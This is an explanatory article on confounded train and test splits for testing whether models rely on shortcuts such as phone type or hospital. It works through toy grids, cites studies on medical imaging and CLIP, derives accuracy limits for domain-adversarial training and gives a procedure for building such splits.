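# Confounded train and test splits for evaluating domain generalisation

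## What a confounded split is and what it is for

A confounded split divides a dataset into training and test data so that some recording condition, such as the phone, the hospital or the background colour, correlates with the right answer in training but not in the test. Benchmark designers build such splits to find out whether a model has learned to recognise what it is supposed to recognise or only the condition that accompanied it in training. The technique belongs to the study of domain generalisation, which is training a model on data from some recording conditions so that it also works under conditions absent from training.

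Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo describes a typical failure in *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford HAI, 2025). Researchers trained a model to detect collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a cue. Such a model can score well on images from the same collection and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

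### A grid of people and phones

Suppose a company wants phones to recognise their owners by the way they move. It has motion recordings of twenty people, each of whom has carried both an iPhone and an Android phone. The *domain attribute* is the phone system, and the two *domains* are iOS and Android. A *class* is a label the model must predict, and here each of the twenty people is a class. The designer sorts the people into two *subject groups*, A (persons 1 to 10) and B (persons 11 to 20), and treats everyone in a group alike. A *cell* is one combination of a class or subject group with a domain. The literature often uses "group" to mean a cell rather than a subject group, as *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) does.

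A confounded split of these recordings looks like this:

| | iOS | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (persons 1–10) | train | test |
| Group B (persons 11–20) | test | train |

In the training cells, knowing the phone system helps predict the person. *UNMASK* (2026) defines an attribute value *a* and a class *y* as linked when P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y). Person 1 accounts for 1/20 of all training recordings, 1/10 of those from iPhones, and none of those from Android phones.

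To see how a model might use that link, suppose person 1 walks like person 11, person 2 like person 12, and so on, so that gait alone narrows every recording down to two people, one in each group. Suppose also that the phone system leaves a detectable trace in the sensor readings. A model that uses only gait has to guess between the two people and is right half the time. If it also uses the phone trace, it is right every time in training, because an iPhone recording there can only come from group A.

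Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, picks the model with the lowest average error on the pooled training data. It minimises (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the model's output for example i, yᵢ the right answer and ℓ a penalty for being wrong. The formula doesn't distinguish cues that will keep working on new data from cues that won't, so training picks the model with 100% training accuracy over the one with 50%. Given a recording of person 1 on an Android phone, the chosen model predicts "person 11", and it gets every recording in the two test cells wrong.

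The phone trace is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the class in the training data but fails when the link between class and domain changes. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a stricter definition. It divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part adds information about the answer beyond what the core part gives in training, but adds none in deployment. The phone trace meets the training condition because it identifies the class when gait is ambiguous. It meets the deployment condition if people choose their phones independently of their group. If the two groups swap phones, the trace is still informative, but in the opposite direction, so it fails the stricter definition and the wider one is more useful.

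### Three ways to split the same recordings

The usual way to test a model is to set aside a random part of the data. If the company had recorded group A only on iPhones and group B only on Android phones, a random fifth of the recordings would have the same link between person and phone as the rest, and the model with the shortcut would score 100% on it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) likewise notes that a model can learn only spurious cues from ordinary training and may still do very well on test data from the training distribution.

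A random split of a balanced pool does not test for shortcuts either. If all four cells are equally full, they stay equally full in the training set, so the phone system does not predict the person and using it does not improve the model's predictions. Balancing the data is a good way to train a model, but it does not show what the same training method would do with data in which the phone system and the person are linked.

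Domain generalisation studies usually hold out a whole domain. On this grid, that means training on both groups' iPhone recordings and testing on both groups' Android recordings. (With more phone systems available, the training data would normally cover several.) Every training recording comes from an iPhone, so the model cannot use the phone to tell people apart. If accuracy falls on Android, the likely reason is that the sensors give different readings and the gait features no longer fit. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022), a paper on training against shortcuts, draws this distinction for standard held-out-domain benchmarks. It notes that accuracy can drop because a new domain lacks stylistic features the model saw in training, even if the model has not relied on any spurious feature.

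| Design | Training cells | Test cells | Best training-set strategy scores, in the toy example | What the designer finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of a confounded pool | A on iOS, B on Android | the same two | 100% | whether the model works on more data of the same kind |
| Held-out domain | A and B on iOS | A and B on Android | 50%, if gait carries over | whether the model works on an unfamiliar phone system |
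| Confounded split | A on iOS, B on Android | A on Android, B on iOS | 0% | whether the model uses the phone system to tell people apart |

A low score on the confounded split may also be partly due to the change of sensor itself, since the model was not trained on any data from person 1 on an Android phone. The pattern of wrong answers helps to separate the causes. A model that guessed at random among all twenty people would choose someone from the wrong group half the time, whereas the model with the shortcut does so every time.

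### Degrees of confounding, and two kinds of test set

The grid above is *fully confounded*: each class occurs in only one training domain. In a *partly confounded* split, most of a class's examples come from one domain, but some do not. The designer might train on 800 recordings per group, 760 from the group's usual phone and 40 from the other. Then 95% of the training data is *aligned* (it follows the link between group and phone) and 5% is *conflicting* (it breaks the link). Papers often describe such a split by its share of conflicting examples, which *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls "bias-conflicting". Another common summary is Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1. Conflicting examples matter for training because they are the only direct evidence in the data that the phone does not determine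 the group.

The test set can also be built in two ways. In an *uncorrelated test set*, class and domain are independent, for example with 200 recordings from each of the four cells. In a *reversed test set*, the link between class and domain is the opposite of the one in training, so a class with 95% iPhone recordings in training has 95% Android recordings in the test. When the training data are fully confounded, the reversed test set contains only conflicting examples.

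A model that always follows the phone in the 95% version would score 95% on test data with the training link, 50% on the uncorrelated set and 5% on the reversed set. A model that ignores the phone and guesses within each pair would score 50% on all three. Both models have the same average on the uncorrelated set, so the designer has to look at the individual cells to tell them apart. The model that follows the phone scores 100% in two cells and 0% in the other two. Averaging also causes trouble in real benchmarks. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that averaging over a mixed test set can hide subsets on which shortcuts do harm.

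Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, ran all three tests on language models. In one task, six open-weight models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. Each solution ended with a user's opinion, and during fine-tuning the sentence "I think this solution is incorrect" followed 95% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the right ones. In the other task, the models had to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies. In the fine-tuning data, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. All three test sets used the same solutions and biographies, and only the opinions or the genders changed. The attorneys were 276 men and 15 women in the matched set, 146 men and 145 women in the uncorrelated set, and 15 men and 276 women in the reversed set.

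The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the ranking is almost completely reversed.

| Task and training data | Same link as in training | Uncorrelated | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths grading, 95% link | 0.961 | 0.563 | 0.062 |
| Maths grading, balanced | 0.707 | 0.703 | 0.688 |
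| Occupation, 95% link | 0.988 | 0.747 | 0.271 |
| Occupation, balanced | 0.958 | 0.949 | 0.938 |

On the matched maths test, the models with the shortcut score far higher than those trained on balanced data (0.961 against 0.707), and anyone who had only that test would have chosen them. Most of their apparent skill came from using the user's opinion. The shortcut did less damage on the occupation task, where the balanced models' scores suggest that the answer is easier to infer from the text. Two tasks are too few to establish that this explains the difference, but the explanation is plausible and fits the toy example, where the phone mattered because gait alone didn't settle the answer.

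### A diagnosis and an identity

In training, the domain can predict one of two kinds of thing, and they make for different tests. In the phone example, it predicts a person's identity. Each class is one person, and the phone system only narrows twenty candidates to ten, so the model has to find something else to tell person 1 from person 2, who both use iPhones. Within a group, the classes differ while the domain stays the same, so the model can learn something from the training data about telling people apart without the domain. *Additive Adversarial Learning for Unbiased Authentication* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) builds on this.

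If all the sick patients in a diagnostic model's training data come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, the model can get a perfect training score by identifying the hospital alone. Neither hospital contributes both sick and healthy patients, so nothing in the data shows whether the designer meant the model to detect the illness or the hospital.

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) built splits of this second kind from breast MRI scans of more than 900 cancer patients. The task was to classify whether a single image slice contained tumour. For one dataset, they took slices with tumour only from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla and slices without tumour only from 3-tesla scanners, in both the training and the validation data. The test data came from 150 randomly chosen patients and had no such link between field strength and tumour. They did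 the same with other attributes, one at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B.

| Attribute linked to the label | Validation (same link) | Test (no link) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split, 400 training patients) | 75 / 76 | 77 / 81 |
| Magnetic field strength | 99 / 99 | 52 / 55 |
| Image upright or flipped | 100 / 100 | 52 / 52 |
| Ethnicity | 85 / 81 | 72 / 71 |
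| Menopause status | 85 / 71 | 71 / 69 |
| Type of surgery | 70 / 75 | 74 / 77 |

When field strength was confounded with the label, the models labelled the 1.5-tesla images as tumour and the 3-tesla images as healthy, although Won and colleagues' example images from the two machines look alike. Ten repetitions with different patients gave the same result, about 100% in validation and about 50% in the test. Ethnicity and type of surgery were just as fully confounded with the label but reduced test performance far less. Some of that reduction may have other causes, since the ethnicity dataset had only 4,974 training images, compared with 19,252 in the random split. A confounded attribute therefore makes a shortcut possible, but a model may use only some of the shortcuts available in its data. *UNMASK* builds this distinction into its definitions.

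The hospital a sample came from is a realistic confounder. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compares large models pre-trained on tissue images and finds that the medical centre a sample came from substantially influenced all of them.

### From dataset bias to confounded splits

Researchers observed that datasets carry recognisable traces of their origin before confounded splits existed. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known collections and trained a simple classifier to name the collection. It was right 39% of the time, against a chance level of 8%. They also found that models for classifying images of cars had an average precision of 53.4% on their own collection and 27.5% on the others. The traces remained in larger and more varied datasets. When Liu and He (2024)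 repeated the test in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, using three huge web collections and a modern network, accuracy was 84.7% against a chance level of 33.3%. Researchers have since run the same test on brain scans, licence plates, text and other data, as *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) describes.

These experiments show that a model can infer the domain from the data, which is a precondition for a shortcut. Testing whether a model trained for another task actually uses the domain requires a split in which the domain predicts the class. In 2019, Liang and colleagues presented the problem as a grid of class groups and domains, with each cell marked "Train" or "Test". They described constructing "a biased learning task" when they applied it to iOS and Android users.

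In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) drew a distinction that is still in use, between what they call *domain generalisation* and *subpopulation shift*. In domain generalisation the test domains are new. For example, a model is trained to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another. In subpopulation shift the test domains also appear in training, but in different proportions, and the score is usually that of the worst domain. In their satellite example, a model had 55.3% accuracy on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa. Some of the datasets combine both kinds of shift.

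Confounded splits do not fit neatly into either category if "domain" means the phone system. In the toy grid, each system supplies half of the recordings in both training and test, and only who uses each system changes. Treating each cell as its own domain makes the distinction usable. A partly confounded split is then a subpopulation shift, because every cell occurs in training and only the proportions change, while a fully confounded split tests on cells that are absent from training. Mucsányi and colleagues use handier terms, "cross-domain" generalisation for cues that are absent from training and "cross-bias" generalisation for new combinations of cues that are present.

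A benchmark that tests how well a model handles new conditions is easily mistaken for one that tests whether it avoids shortcuts. *Spawrious* (2023) points to the satellite data in WILDS, where land-use labels are distributed differently in Africa and elsewhere. The test images are from later years, but the link between region and label is not reversed. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this is typical. On most of the popular benchmarks they examined, models with higher accuracy on data like the training data also had higher accuracy on the shifted test data, and standard training often performed best. If the shift had broken a harmful shortcut, models that relied on it should have ranked lower on the shifted data. Such benchmarks can still measure how well a model handles data from a new hospital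 or camera, but a good score on them is poor evidence that a method removes shortcuts.

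## Deciding what to confound, and whether the task can be solved at all

A confounded split is a fair test only if some method could in principle pass it. Whether one could depends on which attribute the designer links to the class, how complete the link is, and what information methods can use besides the training labels.

### Choosing the attribute

The designer needs an attribute whose link with the class will not hold where the model is to be used, and no dataset can show whether a link will hold there. *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization* (Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2019) describes a dataset for which this judgement could go either way. It contains wearable-device recordings of physical activities, with activities as classes and users as domains. Some unathletic users avoided jogging and climbing stairs, so information about the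 user, such as age, helps to predict jogging. A model may be right to use that information if future users behave the same way. Other activities are missing for the first participants because the researchers added them after the study had begun, when those participants could no longer perform them, and a model that learned from these gaps would be relying on the study's schedule.

The attribute also has to be one that networks are likely to rely on. Networks tend to learn the simplest cue that works (*simplicity bias*). Mucsányi and colleagues cite experiments in which networks relied on colour over scale, scale over shape and shape over orientation, whatever the architecture or training algorithm. If the classes are shapes, linking them to colours therefore makes a harder test than linking them to orientations, because with orientations standard training would probably settle on shape anyway.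 Models may not use even a fully confounded attribute, as with type of surgery in the breast scans, so it is worth training a standard model on the planned split early to see whether it takes the shortcut.

### Two tasks with the same training data

Suppose that 500 scans of sick patients all come from hospital North and 500 scans of healthy patients all come from hospital South. This is called a *diagonal dataset* because only the two diagonal cells in a grid of diagnoses and hospitals contain training data. One team wants a model that recognises the disease, so it labels sick patients 1 and healthy patients 0. A second team wants a model that recognises the hospital, so it labels the same scans 1 for North and 0 for South. The two training files are identical, so any training method will give both teams the same model.

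The reversed test set contains sick patients from South and healthy patients from North. The two teams' correct answers are opposite on each of these scans, so the model's accuracies on the two tasks add up to 100%, and every method averages 50%. For example, if the model scores 90% for the first team, it scores 10% for the second.

Mucsányi and colleagues call a task *underspecified* when several features each allow 100% accuracy on the training set. They conclude that no method can solve the diagonal case without further information, and that papers claiming to have done so usually rely on a hidden source of it. A high score on such a split means that the method relies more on signs of illness than on signs of the hospital, and that something other than the labels led it to do so.

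The phone example is less hopeless, because a model needs gait to tell apart people who share a phone system. But no training recordings show person 1 and person 11 on the same phone system, and in the toy example those two walked alike, so only the phone could separate them. With real people, gait features that distinguish members of the same group will often also distinguish members of different groups. The model then has a usable cue for every comparison, and the split tests whether it uses that cue across groups too.

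### What can supply the missing information

| Extra information | What it can contribute | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Domain labels | They show which classes share a domain, so that a method can compare classes within it. | If each domain contains only one class, they repeat the class labels. |
| Some subjects seen in both domains | They show how the domain changes recordings of the same person. | The change may be different for other people. |
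| Unconfounded examples | They show that the class can change while the domain stays the same. | Standard training may give a small number too little weight. |
| A link that varies between training environments | The right cue keeps the same relation to the class while the shortcut's relation changes. | Nothing varies if the link is complete in every environment. |
| Augmentation, such as random recolouring | It creates training examples in which the attribute no longer predicts the class. | Somebody has to know how to alter the domain without altering the class. |
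| Pretrained features | They bring in distinctions learned from other data. | Those data may include the test combinations, or the same shortcut. |

Domain labels are the least helpful of these in the hospital example, because the column marking which scans came from North is identical to the column of class labels. Mucsányi and colleagues make the same point about treating colours as domains in a diagonal dataset.

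A method that knows which examples are unconfounded can give them more weight. With 760 recordings from a group's usual phone and 40 from the other, each of the 40 would get a weight of 760/40 = 19, so that both phones count equally. A method without domain labels has to find the 40 first. The task becomes harder as that number falls, and at zero the split is diagonal again, with each group recorded only on its usual phone. Some conflicting examples are also needed when the link between the confounder and the label varies in strength across training environments. Colored MNIST, a benchmark of coloured digits, uses this design, with two training environments in which colour predicts the label to different degrees.

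Augmentation can be applied to extracted features instead of recordings. Liang and colleagues extract separate class and domain features, then combine the class features of one example with the domain features of another. For instance, they combine the class features of a five on a red background with the domain features of an example on a green background. If the network doesn't then predict green, they assume that the class features contain some information about the red background, and they correct those features.

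Pretraining is the easiest factor to overlook. A method that starts from a pretrained model also draws on the pretraining data, which may include many sick patients from South. Some studies also allow a few examples from the test conditions, so a method can train several models that rely on different cues and pick the one that fits those examples. Having these examples makes the problem solvable, but the evaluation then tests adaptation to known conditions rather than generalisation to unseen ones.

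### Why removing all information about the domain backfires

One common way to use domain labels is *domain-adversarial training*. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to predict the domain from the features, while the feature extractor is trained to make it fail. If the extractor succeeds completely, the features are independent of the domain. On a fully confounded training set, this conflicts with classification, because features that predict the class also predict the domain.

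In one of Liang and colleagues' splits, the training digits 0 to 4 have a green background and 5 to 9 a pink one. If a model classifies a digit as 7 without using colour, its output still implies a pink background. If all ten digits are equally frequent, the discriminator would therefore penalise a model that classifies every digit correctly, even if it doesn't use colour.

A short derivation gives the cost. Let Y be the class, D the domain, Z the features and Ŷ the class predicted from Z. Since the class determines the domain in training, D = g(Y) for some function g. Whenever the prediction is right, g(Ŷ) is the right domain too. Hence

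P(Ŷ = Y) ≤ P(g(Ŷ) = D) = Σ_d P(g(Ŷ) = d) · P(D = d) ≤ max_d P(D = d).

The middle equality holds because Ŷ depends only on Z, which is independent of D. The last step holds because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. Training accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of the largest domain, which is 50% for the digits and would be 70% if 70% of the images were green. A model can reach 50% with features that merge 0 with 5, 1 with 6 and so on. These features carry no information about colour, and the classifier has to guess between the two digits in a pair.

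Akuzawa and colleagues measure the loss in entropy, H, which is the uncertainty about a variable in bits. Their analysis rests on the inequality

H(D | Z) ≤ H(D | Y) + H(Y | Z).

In words, the uncertainty about the domain given the features is at most the uncertainty about the class given the features plus the uncertainty about the domain given the class. If the features are independent of the domain, H(D | Z) equals H(D). If the class determines the domain, H(D | Y) is zero. Under both conditions H(Y | Z) ≥ H(D), so the features carry at most H(Y) − H(D) bits about the class. Ten equally frequent digits have log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of entropy and two equal colour groups have 1 bit. The remaining 2.32 bits are just enough to distinguish five equally frequent groups, which matches the merged pairs.

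Partial confounding makes the conflict weaker but doesn't remove it. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, a paper on fairness between groups of people, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved that if a two-class model's predictions are independent of the group, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' shares of positive cases. Suppose 95% of North's patients are sick and 5% of South's. A model whose predictions are independent of the hospital must call the same share p of patients sick in both. Its error rate is at least |0.95 − p| in North and |p − 0.05| in South, and these add up to at least 0.90. If the hospitals are equally large, training accuracy is therefore at most 55%. When diagnosis and hospital coincide, the error rates add up to at least 1, and the limit is 50% again.

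These limits apply to the data on which the method enforces independence. Where digits and colours are independent, a model that reads digits perfectly meets the requirement without losing accuracy. The same features therefore meet the requirement on the uncorrelated test set but violate it on the training set, which is the only data the method uses. In practice, designers of such methods keep the penalty weak enough that it does not force full independence. Liang and colleagues gave removing domain information from the class features a tenth of the weight they gave learning the class. In their experiments, a standard domain-adversarial method barely helped on the digits and did worse than standard training on the phones.

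Two milder requirements avoid the conflict but don't help on a diagonal, because both need conflicting examples. Akuzawa and colleagues show that, without labelling errors, features can keep full accuracy only if H(D | Z) is at most H(D | Y), and they propose removing domain information up to that point. In a fully confounded set H(D | Y) is zero, so no domain information can be removed without losing accuracy. Other methods make features independent of the domain within each class. When each class has only one domain, any features meet that requirement, even ones that encode only colour.

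#### Liang and colleagues' theorem on causes

Liang and colleagues described a similar dilemma in terms of causes. According to their Theorem 2, when one attribute causes another, no features can identify the effect with certainty while staying fully independent of the cause, but some may identify the cause with certainty while staying fully independent of the effect. They therefore advise against removing information about an attribute that causes the class.

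Theorem 2 applies to the population, since whether one attribute causes another does not depend on which recordings a designer puts into the training set. The accuracy limit above applies to the training sample and requires no causal link. For example, a phone system does not cause a person's identity, so Theorem 2 gives no reason to keep phone information in the features. The two goals still conflict in a fully confounded sample, because the designer's selection made identity and phone system dependent.

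The second half of the theorem would be false as a statement about the observed data, because if people's identity determines which phone they buy, features that identify the person also reveal the phone. It becomes plausible as a statement about what would happen if phones were handed out at random, which would break a link running from person to phone but not one running from phone to person. The causal question is still useful for choosing the attribute. Age can contribute to an illness, so a model that uses age may be using real evidence, which makes age a poor choice of shortcut.

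### How many cells a model has to see

If the diagonal is not enough, the designer needs to know how many other cells to fill. Early experiments suggested that image networks transfer little of what they learn about one class to another. In *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems*, Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues (2017) generated images of 30 artificial faces and trained two networks from scratch. In training, half the faces appeared only turned to the left and the other half only turned to the right. The networks recognised faces from the unseen side only slightly better than networks trained with every face turned the same way. Stronger regularisation, which is meant to discourage memorising, hardly changed this.

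Light was much less of a problem. When all training faces were frontal and lit from one side, the networks still recognised 95.6% and 93.7% of test images across all light directions. Kortylewski and colleagues suspect that the lack of hard shadows in their images made this easier. How much variation a model needs in training evidently depends on how much the domain changes the recording.

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, varied how many combinations of category and viewpoint the training set covered. They arranged images in a square grid of object categories and viewpoints and held out one cell in every row and column for testing. From the remaining cells they built training sets that covered increasing numbers of cells but had the same total number of images. Each set used the same number of cells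 from every row and column. With six categories and six viewpoints, six cells are for testing and 30 remain. A training set of 70,000 images has about 3,900 per cell if it covers 18 cells, and about 2,300 if it covers all 30.

Accuracy on the held-out cells rose substantially as the training set covered more cells, even though each cell had fewer images. Accuracy on new images from the training cells fell somewhat. Held-out accuracy also rose when the researchers started with the viewpoints closest to the held-out ones and added increasingly distant ones, so the chance that a larger selection contains closer viewpoints does not fully explain the gain.

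The networks were trained to predict both the category and the viewpoint. Two separate networks did much better on held-out cells than one network with shared layers, though the shared network was equal or slightly better on the training cells. Extra size did not explain the gap, since separate networks with an eighth as many neurons still beat a wide shared one. A designer who offers domain labels should therefore not assume that training a model to predict the domain alongside the class will help it on held-out cells.

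The same experiments include an example of information built into the architecture. For digits placed at different positions, the network relied on a pooling step that averages features over the image, making their position matter less. Without that step, digit recognition accuracy in the held-out cells dropped to the baseline.

#### When part of a domain is worse than none

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, ran a larger test with CLIP models. These learn to match images with captions, and they classify an image by choosing the best-fitting class name. The researchers started from mostly natural images of all classes and added artificial domains such as clipart and sketches, with 345 classes in each. They always tested on the same 15 classes in one of the artificial domains, with all 345 class names as possible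 answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Training data | Clipart | Infographic | Painting | Quick drawing | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Natural images and all artificial domains except the test domain | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Natural images and 330 classes of the test domain | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
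| All of the other domains and 330 classes of the test domain | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| The same, plus the 15 test classes in the test domain | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

A model that had seen sketches of 330 classes was slightly worse at recognising sketches of other classes than a model that had seen no sketches, at 28.1% against 30.1%. With clipart and paintings, the model that had seen the domain did slightly better, so it is safer to conclude that seeing most of a domain's classes did not reliably help with the rest. Training on a greater variety of other domains did help with clipart and sketches.

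Kempf and colleagues suspected that a model may learn that every sketch shows one of the 330 classes that appear as sketches in training, just as the phone model learned that every Android recording comes from group B. When they replaced the sketches with sketches of classes that were not possible answers, accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9% with the other domains present, and from 19.2% to 27.1% without them. The replacement sketches came from a different collection, which could account for part of the gain. But accuracy also improved steadily when the researchers mixed the two kinds of sketches and gradually reduced how many of the sketched classes were possible answers, which supports their explanation.

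Quick drawings, which are simple line doodles, were the extreme case. In one comparison, a model recognised 50.7% of drawings from classes it had seen as quick drawings and 1.7% from the other classes. Captions that never named the domain made the drawings' final features more like those of other images, but accuracy on the other classes fell to 0.7%. The model still processed the drawings differently in its earlier layers. Similar final features therefore don't guarantee that what a model has learned in one domain will carry over to another.

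The pattern changed with a base collection of millions of web images, which already included many sketches and cliparts. Models trained on part of the test domain did slightly better than models from which the researchers had withheld it, scoring 48.7% against 46.1% on clipart. Even the supposedly natural-only model recognised 48.3% of the sketches, compared with 19.6% for its counterpart trained on the smaller collection. The two collections differ in more than their sketches, but the larger one shows how easily a pretraining set can contain the cells a designer meant to hold out.

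The researchers also added the missing examples gradually, from 5% to 80% of those available. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion for most domains, with no sign of a threshold above which a model suddenly generalises. For quick drawings, the first examples produced most of the gain.

### The choices this leaves

The first choice is between full and partial confounding. If each domain contains only one class, as with North and South, full confounding is useful for showing that standard training learns the shortcut, or for finding out which cues a pretrained model tends to use. It is poorly suited to ranking methods that start from scratch, because the data doesn't determine which task is intended. Ranking them requires conflicting examples or another stated source of information. If each domain contains many classes, as in person recognition, full confounding is a hard but meaningful test.

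The second choice is how to distribute the conflicting examples. Suppose each of the twenty people contributes 40 training recordings. The last two designs below have the same overall link between group and phone, but they test different things.

| Design | Recordings per person, usual phone + other phone | Aligned share | Person and phone combinations absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully confounded | 40 + 0 for everyone | 100% | 20 |
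| Two people per group use both phones | 20 + 20 for these four, 40 + 0 for the rest | 90% | 16 |
| Everyone occasionally uses the other phone | 36 + 4 for everyone | 90% | 0 |

If four people use both phones, a method can learn from them what a change of phone does, and the test shows whether it applies this to the other sixteen. If instead everyone has a few recordings from the other phone, the test shows whether a method gives rare examples enough weight. Neither the object grids nor the CLIP experiments indicate how many cells are enough, so it is better to try several numbers. The designer could let zero, one, two and four people per group use both phones, keep the total number of recordings constant, and always test on the six people per group who never use both. The designer could also add recordings of people who are not possible answers in the test, since the corresponding sketches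 helped CLIP so much.

The designer should state whether methods may use domain labels, augmentation that targets the confounded attribute, and pretrained models, and what data those models may have been trained on. Recolouring digits at random builds in the knowledge that colour doesn't matter, so comparing a method that does this with one that has to learn it from 40 conflicting examples mostly measures the value of that knowledge. Running standard training with the same pretrained model and augmentation shows how much of a method's score comes from those two things alone.

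## Building a split in which each subject group is seen in one domain only

Building a fully confounded split of people takes five steps once the designer has chosen the attribute and decided what information the methods may use. The example is again the company with recordings of twenty people, here assumed to include 50 iPhone and 50 Android recordings of each person.

### The procedure

The designer starts by finding the people with recordings from both domains. Only they can appear in the test, because it needs recordings from the phone that training leaves out. Each identity label must also belong to just one person. Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues (2026), in *TidyVoice*, checked this for Common Voice, a crowdsourced collection of recordings of people reading sentences aloud, where several people can share an account. They used a speaker-recognition model to compare each account's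 recordings in different languages, and removed 433 of 4,907 multilingual accounts (about 9%) because the voices probably belonged to different people. If such an account stayed in a split by language, the model would have to recognise someone it had never heard. But the filter can also remove an account used by one person who sounds very different in a second language, which is the kind of hard case the test is for.

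Next, the designer divides these people at random into as many groups as there are domains. The groups should be about the same size and similar in age, sex and other traits that the recordings reveal. If group A were mostly men, sex would predict the phone system too, and the designer could not tell which of the two had caused the model's errors.

Each group then gets one training domain, here iOS for group A and Android for group B. It is best to hold back some recordings from these cells. Training on 40 of each person's 50 recordings gives a training set of 800 and leaves 200 for testing the model on each group's training domain.

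The main test uses the swapped cells, group A on Android and group B on iOS. Ten recordings per person give 200 test recordings, and the other 40 can help train a control model whose training data includes everyone on both phones. The control model uses as many training recordings per person as the confounded one, so a difference in their scores cannot come from the amount of data.

| Use of person 1's recordings | iPhone | Android |
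|---|---|---|
| Training the confounded model | 40 | 0 |
| Training the control model | 20 | 20 |
| Test on the familiar phone | 10 | 0 |
| Swapped test | 0 | 10 |

The number of swapped cells grows quickly with the number of domains. Three groups and three domains give three training cells and six test cells, while k groups and k domains give k training cells and k(k − 1) test cells.

People recorded in only one domain cannot be in the swapped test, but they can join the training set as extra classes, which gives the model more people to tell apart on the same phone. Farhadipour and colleagues' results suggest that this can help. They fine-tuned one copy of a speaker-recognition network on 141,623 people who each spoke a single language and another copy on 3,666 people who spoke several. They tested both on other multilingual speakers, within and across languages. The equal error rate (the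 error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) was 4.10% before fine-tuning, 3.07% after training on the multilingual speakers and 1.90% after training on the single-language speakers. The single-language set had 39 times as many people, so the comparison does not show which kind of speaker is more useful per person.

Extra recordings of the same people probably help less than recordings of new people. In experiments with images of objects, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that accuracy still fell by 60–80% on unseen combinations, even with four times as much data from the same training combinations. More classes and more combinations both helped.

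### Two formal conditions

In 2019, Liang and colleagues stated two conditions for such a split. Let y be an example's class and d its domain.

1. No pair (y, d) occurs in both training and test. If C is the set of pairs in each part, then C_train ∩ C_test = ∅.
2. No class occurs in more than one training domain. If G_r is the set of classes with training examples from domain r, then G_r ∩ G_s = ∅ whenever r ≠ s.

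A split can meet only one of the two conditions. A random split of a fully confounded pool meets condition 2 but breaks condition 1, because the test set contains the same pairs as the training set. Suppose instead that the training set has nineteen people on both phones and person 1 only on an iPhone, and the test set has person 1 on an Android phone. This split meets condition 1 but breaks condition 2. Kaai and Hossain (2023) study such mixtures in *Domain Generalization for Domain-Linked Classes*, using classes that occur in several domains to help those that occur in only one.

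Recognition also requires every person in the test to have training recordings from some domain, since the model can only name people it was trained on. The 200 recordings held back from the familiar cells break condition 1, so they belong in a separate test with its own score.

### Phones, faces and digits

Liang and colleagues built three splits following these rules. For the phone task, they recorded data from motion sensors, such as accelerometers and gyroscopes, for 29 people. They cut the recordings into two-second pieces and described each piece by 191 statistical features, which gave 5,144 samples. Twelve people had used both phone systems. The other seventeen had used only one, and all went into the training set.

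| | Persons 1–6 | Persons 7–12 | Persons 13–15 | Persons 16–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iOS | train | test | no data | train |
| Android | test | train | train | no data |

The training set therefore has twenty people on iOS and nine on Android. Adding the seventeen lowered the score for random guessing from 1/12 (8.3%) to 1/29 (3.4%), although none of them could be the right answer in the test. A designer who adds such people should add similar numbers to each domain where possible, and report results with and without them.

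The face task uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with eyeglasses as the domain attribute. Liang and colleagues kept people who had at least 20 images and wore glasses in 30% to 70% of them, so everyone had at least six images with glasses and six without. This left 211 people. Half of them appear with glasses in training and without glasses in the test, and the other half do the reverse.

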